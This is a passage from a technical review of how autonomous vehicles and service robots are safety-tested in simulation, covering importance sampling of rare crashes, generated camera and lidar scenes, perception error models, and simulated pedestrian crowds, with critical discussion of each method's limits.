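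Feng and colleagues confirmed that the two methods agree, but the check is fairly imprecise. At that crash rate, the 234 million natural tests contained only about 37 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 27%. The comparison for each type of crash is even less precise.

Longer trips also worked, here on three lanes:

| Length of each test | Natural tests needed | Generated tests needed | Saving |
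|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |

In a simulation of a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany, the method needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.91 million, about 2,370 times fewer.

### A real car in virtual traffic

Reducing the number of tests matters most on the track, where time is expensive. According to *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024), plain sampling is almost hopeless when engineers can run no more than 100 tests.

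Feng and colleagues put an earlier version of Autoware in a Lincoln MKZ and drove it around two Michigan tracks, a 4-kilometre highway loop and the streets of Mcity. The car was alone on the track. A simulator tracked its position, moved virtual cars around it, and sent it their positions by radio with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The real car braked and swerved in response to the virtual ones.

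The estimate reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. In natural traffic, it would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests. This is a reduction of more than 100,000 times, far larger than in any of the simulations, and it accounts for the upper end of the paper's headline range of 10³ to 10⁵.

The extra factor of about 100 needs careful interpretation. Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps with their full traffic model, which is a lot for a university group, so they used a simplified model on the track, and the crash rates they measured apply to that simplified traffic. For so few tests to be enough, the car must also have crashed often, in at least one test in six on the highway loop even if all the weights were equal. The trials show that the method runs on a real vehicle, but they are weak evidence about how often this car would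 crash on a public road.

The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions directly, so it never had to detect them. Liu and colleagues also supplied the positions directly when they repeated the Mcity trial with Autoware.Universe. They saw crashes on the track, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light, but gave no crash rate for the repeat trial.

### When the surrogate is wrong

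The 2021 method uses a surrogate to decide which moments are dangerous, and its estimate can be wrong if the surrogate is a poor match for the program under test. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated a car overtaking two others. They used a surrogate more cautious than the program under test, and the estimate failed to converge to the true crash rate.

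The estimate was still unbiased in theory. But the surrogate had classified some dangerous moments as harmless, so the crashes they led to stayed as rare as in natural traffic, and a test of any practical size would probably miss them.

Yang and colleagues first averaged three surrogates, which were normal, aggressive and cautious. The estimates converged for all three programs they tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than natural traffic. Next they made the test adaptive, using 35,000 to 49,000 runs to learn which mixture of surrogates best matched each program. The reduction rose to 43 to 46 times, which is useful but small compared with the thousands in the Michigan experiments. One of the programs was also identical to one of the surrogates, which made its mixture easy to learn. No mixture can reveal a danger that all the surrogates miss.

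Adaptive tests had already worked in simpler settings. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adjusted the sampling after every step. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, this method needed 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling.

When a test changes q as it goes, a crash found in an early run can get a very large weight. Suppose a crash has a natural probability of 0.001, and the first round of the test gave it a probability of 0.0001 while the second gave it 0.1. If the first round finds the crash, its weight is 10, enough to dominate the estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses an established remedy, dividing the natural probability by the average q over all rounds. With two rounds of equal size, the average is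 about 0.05 and the weight is about 0.02, whichever round found the crash. The estimate remains unbiased and varies much less.

Some developers instead use subset simulation, which splits a rare event into stages. If one run in 100 brings two cars within 5 metres, one in 100 of those brings them within 1 metre, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash, the crash rate is one in a million, even though no single stage is very rare. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* said that they already use such techniques and that the main difficulty is scenarios with many variables.

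### When the traffic is wrong

More tests can make up for a poor q, the distribution used to sample the tests, but not for a wrong P, the model of natural traffic. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimate has the same expected value as one from tests sampled from P. If P is wrong, their method will converge quickly on the wrong crash rate.

The extreme case is an action with zero probability in the model. If a tester forces that action and the car crashes, the weight is 0 / q = 0, so the crash adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, and running more tests doesn't fix this. In both Michigan highway models, background cars cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², although a hard stop on dry asphalt is about 7 m/s². The car ahead therefore never makes a full emergency stop, and the estimate leaves out every crash that would need one. Giving the software perfect position data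 similarly leaves out every crash that begins with a failure to see something.

The 2021 paper calls a manoeuvre with zero frequency in the data "impossible", which is too strong. The recordings contain about 14,000 lane changes, all on dry highways in daylight. By the same arithmetic as for crash-free miles, a kind of lane change that never appears in them could still make up about one in 4,700 lane changes (3 in 14,000). That would make it far more common than the crashes the method is meant to count.

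A traffic model can also include rare behaviour but give it the wrong probability. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that driver models fitted to real traffic often fail to reproduce real collision rates because they reproduce extreme behaviour inaccurately. The 2021 results may be an example. The rule-based program, little more than a car-following formula with lane changes, crashed once every 513,000 miles, slightly less often than human drivers on American highways. It seems more likely that the simulated traffic was too easy than that the formula drives as well as a person.

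The Michigan group now adds human mistakes to its simulation. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each simulated driver has a small chance at every moment of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The group runs the simulation, compares the frequency of each type of crash with real records, adjusts the chance of each kind of mistake by at most a factor of two, and runs the simulation again. The simulated drivers end up with 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

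This close match is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the 2025 version of the work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the group tuned the mistakes to five years of Michigan crash data, and the comparison uses data from the same years. A model can also reach the right total with the wrong mix, such as too many inattentive drivers and too few reckless ones. Software that handles inattentive drivers well would then look safer than it is.

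Errors in the traffic model matter less when the difference that engineers want to detect is large. Autoware.Universe's estimated crash rate, from about 3,500 laps, is roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Even if the traffic model made that estimate ten times too high, the software would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver. Waymo reports about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a five- or sixfold difference, and a tenfold error could hide or reverse a difference of that size.

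## How are the camera and lidar images of a dangerous event made?

The attacks described so far produce the position of every car and pedestrian at every moment. That is enough to test a planner whose input is a list of nearby objects, but an end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes lidar scans, into a path for the car. (Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and each scan is a cloud of points in space.) To test how such a model handles a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, engineers need camera images of the scene, and lidar scans if the model uses them. Software with separate modules also needs sensor data if engineers want to test its perception module, which the Michigan track tests bypassed.

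The images also have to match what the car's own cameras would produce. *ZYT-World* (2026) requires the number of cameras, their projection and calibration, the resolution and the pixel statistics to match those of the production vehicle. Otherwise the model may make mistakes it would never make with the car's cameras. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional simulators look too different from real streets to evaluate models trained on real recordings. Many developers therefore start from recordings, or from networks trained on them, and their methods differ in how much of the scene is generated rather than recorded.

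### Altering a recording

Changing the weather or light in a real recording requires the least invention. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model from the British company Wayve that can vary the look of real driving sequences. The model keeps the road layout and everyone's movements as the car recorded them, and invents the appearance of each surface.

Those movements can be wrong for the new weather. If engineers turn a dry afternoon into a rainy night, the recorded drivers still follow and brake as they did on dry asphalt. If the engineers change only the camera images, the lidar scan still shows a dry afternoon. A network that redraws every pixel to darken the street may also erase a pedestrian in dark clothing.

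Inserting an object keeps most of the original picture and adds a synthetic object with its shadow and reflections. The object has to hide what is behind it and match the surrounding light. In a lidar scan, engineers also have to remove the points that the new object would block. AdvSim, an earlier system, adjusted lidar scans in this way when it changed other vehicles' paths.

Neither method works well in a closed loop. The cameras recorded the street only from the path that the car took, so if the software under test steers off that path, no picture exists from the car's new position. To make one, engineers need a three-dimensional model of the street.

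### Rebuilding the street

In 3D Gaussian splatting, that model is a large collection of soft coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size and shape, a colour, and an opacity that fades from its centre along a bell curve. To compute one pixel, a program sorts the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and blends them:

pixel colour = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If a dark blob with opacity 0.8 lies in front of a solid white wall, the pixel is 80% dark and 20% white. Engineers can move a car by moving its blobs, or compute the view from a position the real camera never occupied.

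*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to turn ordinary recordings into dangerous scenarios. Older methods adjust the blobs until the computed pictures match the recorded ones, which takes about 20 minutes per scene. RiskStage's network predicts the blobs directly from pictures from six cameras in 22 seconds, and labels each blob with a category such as road, vehicle or vegetation. The blobs labelled as road give a map of where a car could drive.

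Next, the system picks an attacking car from a library of ten, choosing the one whose colour is closest to that of a real car in the scene. It tries starting points 8 to 18 metres away, with headings close to the direction of the road and speeds close to those of nearby traffic. A diffusion model trained on traffic then proposes paths, and a cost steers the search towards the lowest total. Besides penalties for leaving the road or hitting third parties, the cost includes a term that equals

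- 0, if the attacker hits the car on its recorded path and the car has an escape
- 3, if it hits the car and the system finds no escape
- between 1 and 2, if it misses, with more for a wider miss

The system looks for an escape by trying many combinations of braking, accelerating and moving sideways. An escape has to stay on the road and avoid both the attacker and the recorded traffic. In 150 attempts where the search considered only the attacker, 15% of the collisions had no escape. The share fell to 1% when the search also considered the road and the traffic.

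The escape test makes it easy for an attack to count as escapable, though. It allows braking at up to 9.43 m/s², a figure from a tyre test. At that rate, a car moving at 10 m/s could stop in 5.3 metres, instead of the 7 metres assumed earlier for a hard stop. The car may also have to begin its escape the moment the attacker appears.

Finally, the system renders the attacking car together with the street and uses another network to correct its lighting. Xie and colleagues compared the results with two methods that generate video.

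| | Time per valid scenario | Scenes with at least one | Image score (FID) | Video score (FVD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 1,247 s | 55% | 25.9 | 80.9 |
| SafeMVDrive | 1,487 s | 21% | 23.3 | 131.6 |
| RiskStage | 112 s | 79% | 6.8 | 16.6 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of pictures. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets' averages and spreads are. For a single number with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it would be

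(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

FVD does the same for short videos. Lower is better for both.

RiskStage is 11 to 13 times faster, which is easy to believe because it computes most of each picture from a model it already has. The coverage figures are less comparable because Xie and colleagues calculated the rivals' coverage from the scenarios those teams had supplied.

The image scores measure little of how realistic the attacking car looks. The reference pictures are the original recordings of the same scenes at the same moments, and most of each RiskStage picture is copied from one of them. The system therefore scores better when it changes less of the copy. Its FID (lower is better) was 15.9 when it corrected the lighting in every frame and 10.7 when it corrected only the frames that the inserted car visibly changed. An attacking car with badly wrong reflections would barely affect either score.

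Reconstruction also gets worse away from the recorded views. The typical pixel error is about 2% of full brightness for pictures that the network received as input, and about 7% for pictures held back from it. Even the held-back pictures come from the recorded drive, because no real photograph exists of the view after a simulated swerve.

RiskStage avoids this difficulty by rendering its training and test pictures from the recorded path. The tests are therefore open-loop, meaning that a model's decision to brake does not change the next picture. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that simulators such as AlpaSim and HUGSIM render reconstructed scenes along whatever path the software chooses. In that paper's AlpaSim tests, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements.

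*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) moves cars that were already in the recording. If the cameras saw a car only from behind, its reconstruction has no front. The system therefore records which of eight sides of each car the cameras saw, and rejects cars with too little coverage for the planned attack. A repair network then fills gaps in the images, and people remove the failures that automatic checks miss. Of 259 candidates, 188 passed. Each took about 19.5 minutes on average, mostly because reconstructing a street took about an hour.

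They also measured whether driving models could see the attackers, which is closer to what a test needs than an image score.

| Driving model | Detects an attacker 5 to 15 metres away | 15 to 25 metres away | 25 to 35 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 98.0% | 90.7% | 65.0% |
| SparseDrive | 99.5% | 90.4% | 71.8% |

These rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the scenarios had already passed a check that a detector could find the attacker. It is also unclear how much of the drop with distance comes from the reconstruction, since real cars are harder to detect at 30 metres too. Both papers also tested whether training on such pictures makes a model safer.

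### Generating the whole scene

A world model generates sensor data without a reconstruction of the street. It produces the next moment of data from the previous moments and the car's latest action, adds the result to its history, and repeats.

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. (Google has since announced a successor, Genie 4, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*.) Google DeepMind first trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, mostly unrelated to Waymo's cars. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar scans like those from its own sensors, along with the camera images. The general videos are meant to supply knowledge of things the fleet has never encountered, such as tornadoes, and the further training is meant to convert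 it into Waymo's sensor formats.

Engineers can control the model by giving it driving actions, for instance to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can specify the layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, and describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded there.

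How much of the data comes from real sensors depends on how the world model is used. When it converts a dashcam video, the camera footage is real and the model infers the lidar scan from it. When it replays a recorded drive along a different route, the start is real and the rest is increasingly invented. When it generates a scene from text alone, all of the data is invented. Waymo says that Gaussian reconstructions break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original, while its model keeps producing consistent images. This is an advantage, but it makes errors harder to notice, because the model fills in parts of the street that the cameras never saw with something plausible, where a reconstruction would leave a visible hole.

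Waymo's demonstration videos, which include a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road, show that the model can produce convincing and varied scenes in camera and lidar form. In the announcement, Waymo gives no accuracy measurements, such as how close the generated lidar points are to real ones, how reliably road users follow the specified layout, or whether its driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one. There may be no real scan to compare with the elephant scene.

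In Geng and colleagues' platform, the image generator controls less of the scene. A traffic simulator tracks every road user's position and chooses the attacker's path, and the generator draws the camera views from the simulator's lane markings and boxes around each road user. Almost any attack from the earlier sections could supply those positions. Using fewer denoising steps per image is faster but lowers image quality, raising FID from 12.1 with 20 steps to 23.6 with three. The generator may also leave out a car that the simulator still tracks. The driving model can then crash into a car it could not have seen, and the test records this as a failure.

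### Measurements of generated scenes

Other developers have published figures that Waymo has not. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2026) tests two models that generate camera video and lidar together from a layout and a written description. One makes finished clips, and the other is a faster version for live simulation.

| | Clip model | Live model |
|---|---|---|
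| Vehicles match the layout (F1) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Cyclists match the layout (F1) | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pedestrians match the layout (F1) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Objects that receive enough lidar points | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Weather matches the description | 90.9% | 81.0% |
| Video quality as rated by people (1 to 3) | 1.72 | 1.39 |

F1 combines missing objects and invented ones:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + invented)

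If a layout contains 100 pedestrians, an F1 of 0.39 could mean that the video shows 39 of them, omits 61 and adds 61 that are not in the layout. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the automatic checker or in the layouts, which were made by imperfect perception software. But human raters also gave pedestrians the lowest marks of the five kinds of scene element they judged. Inaccurate pedestrians are a serious weakness in a test about a pedestrian behind a van.

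The quality ratings are low too. Raters gave a 1 to any video with severe flaws or a physically impossible event, however brief. The live model's videos averaged 1.39, so at least 61% of them got a 1.

The live model works in blocks of 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds, and needs the controls for a whole block before it starts generating images. A car at 10 m/s travels 4 metres in that time, so the driving software may not be able to react to a new danger as quickly as it would on a street. With seven cameras and lidar, the model ran at 16.7 frames a second on 16 processors, short of the 30 needed for real time. NVIDIA says using the models to test driving software would require separate closed-loop validation.

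Distances can be wrong even when the picture looks right. *PhysWAM* (2026) describes a driving model that predicts future images and depths. It compares the predicted depths with the real lidar scan from the same future moment. The average error was 17.5% of the true distance two seconds ahead and 23.2% four seconds ahead. For an object 20 metres away, that is 3.5 and 4.6 metres, enough to turn a near miss into a crash. Some of the error comes from failing to predict what other people would do, which matters less in a simulator where engineers decide what people do.

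The most useful thing to measure for closed-loop tests is whether the generated world responds correctly to the car's actions. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) gave two open driving world models, Vista and Epona, the same 400 sets of commands. A separate network then estimated from each generated video how the car had moved.

| | Vista | Epona |
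|---|---|---|
| Video score (FVD, lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Car performs the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before it drifts more than half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista had the slightly better video score but followed commands much less well. A comparison of two models is too small to show how often this happens, but it does show that a model with a good image score may not respond well to commands. Both models handled starting and stopping poorly. If the software under test brakes hard but the generated street keeps approaching at speed, the simulator is at fault for the resulting crash.

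Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. World models learn mostly from recordings of normal driving, which contain few of the emergency stops and sharp swerves that dangerous scenarios are meant to provoke. The curse of rarity therefore affects the simulator as well as the driving software. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting results for rare events separately, because average urban driving is a weak test.

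A direct check would compare how the same software behaves in the same event on a road and in simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) comes close. It took ordinary events, such as junctions, bends and stops, from road tests of an end-to-end model, replayed the first two seconds of each, and simulated the next eight in a closed loop. Measures such as distance from the lane centre and from the nearest road user correlated highly with the same measures from the road. Such a comparison is much harder for dangerous events because, as *DriveE2E* (2025) points out, real traffic never repeats itself and controlling it would endanger other people.

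### Imitating the detector's mistakes

Engineers can sometimes skip the images altogether. A perception error model takes the true positions of everyone in a simulation and returns what the car's perception module might have reported, with some objects missing, misplaced or misclassified. The planner then acts on this flawed list:

true scene → perception error model → reported scene → planner

Engineers fit the model by running a real detector on recordings and comparing its output with the correct labels. The errors should depend on where an object is, what kind of object it is, and how much of it is hidden. They also have to persist over time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, at ten frames a second. If each miss were independent, five in a row starting at a given frame would have a probability of

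0.1⁵ = 0.00001

But a detector that has just missed someone will often miss them again. If the chance of a second miss is 90%, the probability is

0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066

which is more than 6,000 times as high. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, the car stopped 3 metres short. Five missed frames delay its braking by half a second, in which it travels another 5 metres and hits the pedestrian. An error model with the right miss rate but independent misses would almost never produce this crash. One published model, built from the detector in Baidu's Apollo and the nuScenes recordings, uses a hidden Markov model, which moves between states such as "detected" and "missed" with set probabilities.

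Such an error model takes little compute to run, so it suits methods that need thousands or millions of tests, such as importance sampling. Warner and colleagues used a very simple version when they added position errors in their truck tests. Other researchers have searched for errors that barely lower a detector's usual accuracy score but still make the planner crash the vehicle, so an error model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it produces the dangerous mistakes.

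The substitute is good enough when the planner works from a list of objects and engineers want to test how the planner handles kinds of error they have already measured. It cannot show how the detector would react to something absent from those measurements, such as an overturned lorry or a street on fire. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects that engineers can add errors to, so they generally still have to make the images to test it.

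## How are simulated crowds built?

A robot that carries parcels along a pavement or laundry through a hospital moves among people who don't keep to lanes and may stop or turn at any moment. To test it in simulation, engineers need a rule for how each simulated person walks and responds to the robot. Depending on the rule they choose, the same robot can look like the safest or the most dangerous in a comparison.

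### Walking by forces

In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed treating pedestrians as if forces pushed them around. The forces stand for motives, such as wanting to reach a door or to keep clear of a stranger. At every step the simulator adds them up to get an acceleration:

acceleration = (v⁰e − v) / τ + pushes from other people + pushes from walls + attractions + random fluctuation

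- In the first term, v is the person's velocity, e is the direction of their next waypoint, and v⁰ is the speed they would like to walk. The term pulls them back to that speed and direction, and τ, set to 0.5 seconds, controls how quickly.
- Each other person creates a discomfort of 2.1 × e^(−b/0.3), where b measures closeness in metres. The push points the way discomfort falls fastest, and counts half if its source is outside a 200-degree field of view.
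- Walls push in the same way, but over a shorter range.
- Attractions are things like friends, street performers and shop windows.
- The fluctuation covers hesitation and deliberate oddities.

Walkers leave room for one another's next steps, so b depends on where the other person is going. Let d₁ be the distance to that person now, d₂ the distance to where they will be in two seconds, and s the distance they will walk in that time. Then

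b = ½ × √((d₁ + d₂)² − s²)

Suppose two people walk towards each other at 1.34 m/s, the average preferred speed in Helbing and Molnár's simulations. They are 2 metres apart, and their paths are 20 centimetres out of line. In two seconds each would walk 2.68 metres, ending up 0.68 metres past the other's present position. For either of them,

d₁ = √(2² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.010, d₂ = √(0.68² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.709, and b ≈ 0.229

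The push is (2.1 / 0.3) × e^(−0.229/0.3) ≈ 3.27, multiplied by how fast b grows as the person moves. Because b grows by 1.13 metres per metre of movement sideways and by 0.11 per metre backwards, the push is about 3.7 m/s² sideways and 0.35 m/s² backwards. The first term is zero because both people already have the velocity they want.

If the simulator updates ten times a second, each person gains 0.37 m/s sideways in this step and moves almost 4 centimetres aside. The gap between their paths grows from 20 to about 27 centimetres. In the next step, the first term starts pulling them back into line.

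If the walkers had been exactly head-on at this range, b would be zero and the formula would give no direction. The random fluctuation breaks such ties. Helbing and Molnár left the fluctuation out of their simulations, but their walkers entered at random positions, so exact ties would hardly ever arise.

The simulated crowds formed lanes of people walking the same way and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces how crowds flow, but little evidence that it reproduces how one person reacts to a machine.

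### Half the responsibility each

The other common rule is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. For each pair of agents, it finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time, and each agent makes half of that change. Among the velocities that satisfy this condition for every neighbour, an agent then picks the one closest to its preferred velocity.

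Suppose two people, each 60 centimetres wide, will meet in two seconds with their centres offset sideways by only 20 centimetres. To avoid colliding, they need another 40 centimetres of sideways separation, which takes a relative sideways speed of about 0.2 m/s, so each supplies 0.1 m/s. If one of them does nothing, the other's half leaves them 20 centimetres short. The other recalculates at every step, but each time still assumes that the first will make half the correction.

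ORCA guarantees that nobody collides if everyone follows the rule and can change speed and direction instantly. This is convenient for simulating a crowd, but in a safety test the pedestrians may prevent collisions that the robot should have avoided itself. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran 500 tests in which ORCA pedestrians crossed a circle 8 metres wide, and 500 more in which the pedestrians could not see the robot.

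| How the robot steers | Collisions when people see it | Collisions when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0% | 57% |
| CADRL, a learned method that considers one person at a time | 3% | 22% |
| LSTM-RL, a learned method with a memory network | 2% | 3% |
| Chen and colleagues' learned method | 0% | 0% |

An engineer who looked only at the first column might choose ORCA as one of the two safest methods. Part of its improvement may come from an extra 10-centimetre margin that Chen and colleagues added when the robot was visible, but most of it must come from the pedestrians, since ORCA relies on them to do half of every manoeuvre. A real pedestrian who is looking the other way would not do their half.

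Most simulation studies use cooperative crowds driven by social forces or ORCA, according to a review of published tests in *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis, 2024). The paper cites an earlier survey in which a "blind" robot that drove straight ahead could outperform advanced planners.

They also ran eight steering methods through a room with 15 people, and in some conditions replaced up to seven of the cooperative people with others who walked straight on or stood still. Success fell as the crowds became less helpful, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Some of that correlation reflects the difference between the two cooperative models, because social-force pedestrians gave way much more readily than ORCA ones. Crowding was even more strongly correlated with success, at −0.88.

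### Crowds that cannot see the robot

Log replay uses recordings of real pedestrians, so it doesn't need an invented rule for how people walk. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts a simulated robot among pedestrians from 33 recorded episodes, each up to a minute long, with an average of 44 people per episode. If the robot hits someone, the program records a collision and the person keeps walking as recorded.

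A robot steered by social forces completed 32 of the 33 episodes without touching anyone. ORCA completed 24, a version of CADRL 18, and a planner that ignored people 9. Biswas and colleagues had set the ORCA robot to take full responsibility for avoiding people, but it still hit somebody in eight episodes, often because it reacted too late. The planner that ignored people did worst in this test, although such a robot can outperform the others when the crowd is cooperative.

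Biswas and colleagues defend replaying recorded pedestrians by arguing that a considerate robot should not make people change course. They think this holds in a busy atrium, where cutting across a stream of people is rude whoever does it, or in a hospital, where a laundry robot should give way to a nurse. They accept that it fails in a supermarket aisle, where a shopper walking alone down the middle would normally move over for someone coming the other way, but a recorded shopper never will. A recorded pedestrian can also walk into the back of a robot that has properly stopped, just as a replayed car can run into a car that is braking.

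Pedestrians simulated with ORCA give way too readily, while replayed pedestrians don't react to the robot at all. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes the two behaviors, varying the ratio of pedestrians who adapt to the robot to those who don't. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) instead hides the robot from pedestrians during training, so that it learns to take full responsibility for avoiding collisions, and makes it visible in testing for realism. This makes the test easier than the training in this respect, so a low collision rate may be partly due to pedestrians avoiding the robot.

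Blind crowds, which don't react to the robot, may be better for training. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, extracted 6,075 episodes from videos of city walks and trained a robot among the replayed pedestrians. They trained other robots among social-force pedestrians and among pedestrians controlled by a learned prediction model, then tested every robot in all three kinds of crowd. The robot trained among replayed pedestrians did best overall. Wang and colleagues credit the variety of real human movement, though having to avoid people who never give way may also have helped.

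Even when simulated pedestrians react to the robot, the details of their behavior can change which steering method performs better. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer, for each of 202 fictional people, questions about meeting a robot. They converted the answers into walking speeds, preferred distances and willingness to yield, then told the model that the same people had a deadline. When they compared steering methods in pairs, adding the deadline reversed 8.6% of the rankings based on the robot's travel time and 22.4% of the rankings based on pedestrian delay. They did not fit the conversion to real movements, so the experiment does not show how much real hurry would change the rankings.

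### Learned crowds with bodies

A crowd model trained on recordings can generate new paths and still react to the robot. Twice a second, the model in *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) uses the robot's current position to replan the movement of everyone within 6 metres of it. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 70 centimetres between plans.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *NavIsaacLab*, also give the pedestrians bodies, because a robot with cameras could use the turn of someone's shoulders to predict where they will go. A diffusion model plans each person's path for the next five seconds from their past movement, their neighbours and a map. A second network then moves a simulated body with 24 joints along that path. It learns by trial and error from the reward

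style + 0.5 × task

The style score comes from a discriminator, a network that compares the movement with motion-capture recordings of real people. The task score rewards staying on the path and facing forwards, and penalises wasted effort.

To measure realism, Xia and colleagues first had the bodies imitate recorded clips of walking, running and turning. Body parts were 22 centimetres out of place on average. The controller succeeded on 64.6% of the clips, meaning that its average error never exceeded half a metre.

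They next compared the diffusion model's paths with social-force paths, using the same bodies in eight scenes with 3 to 15 people.

| Outcome for simulated pedestrians | Social-force paths | Diffusion paths |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| Collision with another agent | 17.2% | 7.8% |
| Collision with the surroundings | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Fall | 5.0% | 1.1% |

The simulated bodies can clearly follow the learned paths more easily. But these figures measure reliability more than realism, and the simulated people still bump into somebody on 8% of their walks, which is more often than real people do.

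Xia and colleagues sorted real poses into 50 or 100 typical groups. NavIsaacLab's pedestrians used about 90% of the groups, compared with about a third for the ready-made animated people in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. On a measure of difference from real motion, NavIsaacLab's pedestrians scored 0.33 and the animated people 0.77. Some advantage was likely because the controller had learned from the same motion-capture collection. NavIsaacLab did worse than the animations on another measure, apparently the distance from each pose to the centre of its group (0.31 against 0.23 with 50 groups, where lower is better). Its pedestrians seem to move in more varied ways, but some of their poses may be less typical of real people.

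None of these tests measures how people respond to a robot. A simulated pedestrian could walk exactly like a real one but step aside for the robot far more readily.

Simulating the bodies also takes a lot of computation. With 64 pedestrians and no robot, one graphics card computed 175 steps a second across all of them, fewer than three per pedestrian. Wang and colleagues' replay simulator, which tracks only positions and velocities, ran at about 1,000 steps a second on a newer card.

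### Behaviour the crowds leave out

**Children running.** In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, preferred speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s, and nobody exceeds 1.3 times their preferred speed. Only about one walker in 10,000 could reach 3 m/s, a modest run. Tan and colleagues cap preferred speed at 1.8 m/s. NavIsaacLab, by Xia and colleagues, includes running in its motion clips but leaves different body types to future work. Stratton and colleagues' simulator represents everyone as a disc of the same size, and *SidewalkBench* (2026) gives every pedestrian a collision cylinder with a radius of 30 centimetres. A small child therefore takes up as much room as an adult in both.

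Stratton and colleagues say that distraction, rushing and changes of mind make a robot's task harder, and they contrast this behaviour with the cooperative crowds in most studies. Their own inattentive pedestrians either walk straight on or stand still, which is a crude substitute for a person who looks up from a phone at the last moment and jumps the wrong way.

**Groups and curiosity.** In the social force model, attraction holds friends together or draws someone towards a street performer, but Helbing and Molnár left it out of their simulations for simplicity. Recorded crowds contain real groups, but a replayed group never splits to let the robot through. Its members also never approach the robot out of curiosity, because the recordings in SocNavBench had no robot in them. Tan and colleagues' fictional people can continue, slow down, stop, yield, pass or detour, but they can't choose to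 approach.

Unlike pedestrians modeled as discs, NavIsaacLab's pedestrians can fall over, but Xia and colleagues count each fall as a controller failure and try to eliminate falls. As the simulator improved, a robot trained in it would meet fewer people on the ground.

*Beyond Isolation* (2026) examined how navigation models responded when a pedestrian they were interacting with paused briefly. Human operators waited correctly in 81.8% of cases, while the models typically abandoned the interaction too early or kept moving and came too close to the person.

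## How are crowds made hazardous for a robot?

To make a simulated crowd hazardous, engineers must first decide what counts as harm. For cars, harm mostly means collisions. A robot moving at walking pace can hurt people by bumping into them, and can also trip them, block their way or stop suddenly in front of them.

### Kinds of harm

The damage done by a bump depends on its force. If a robot of mass m and speed v stops over a distance d against somebody who can't move back, the average force is

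m × v² / (2 × d)

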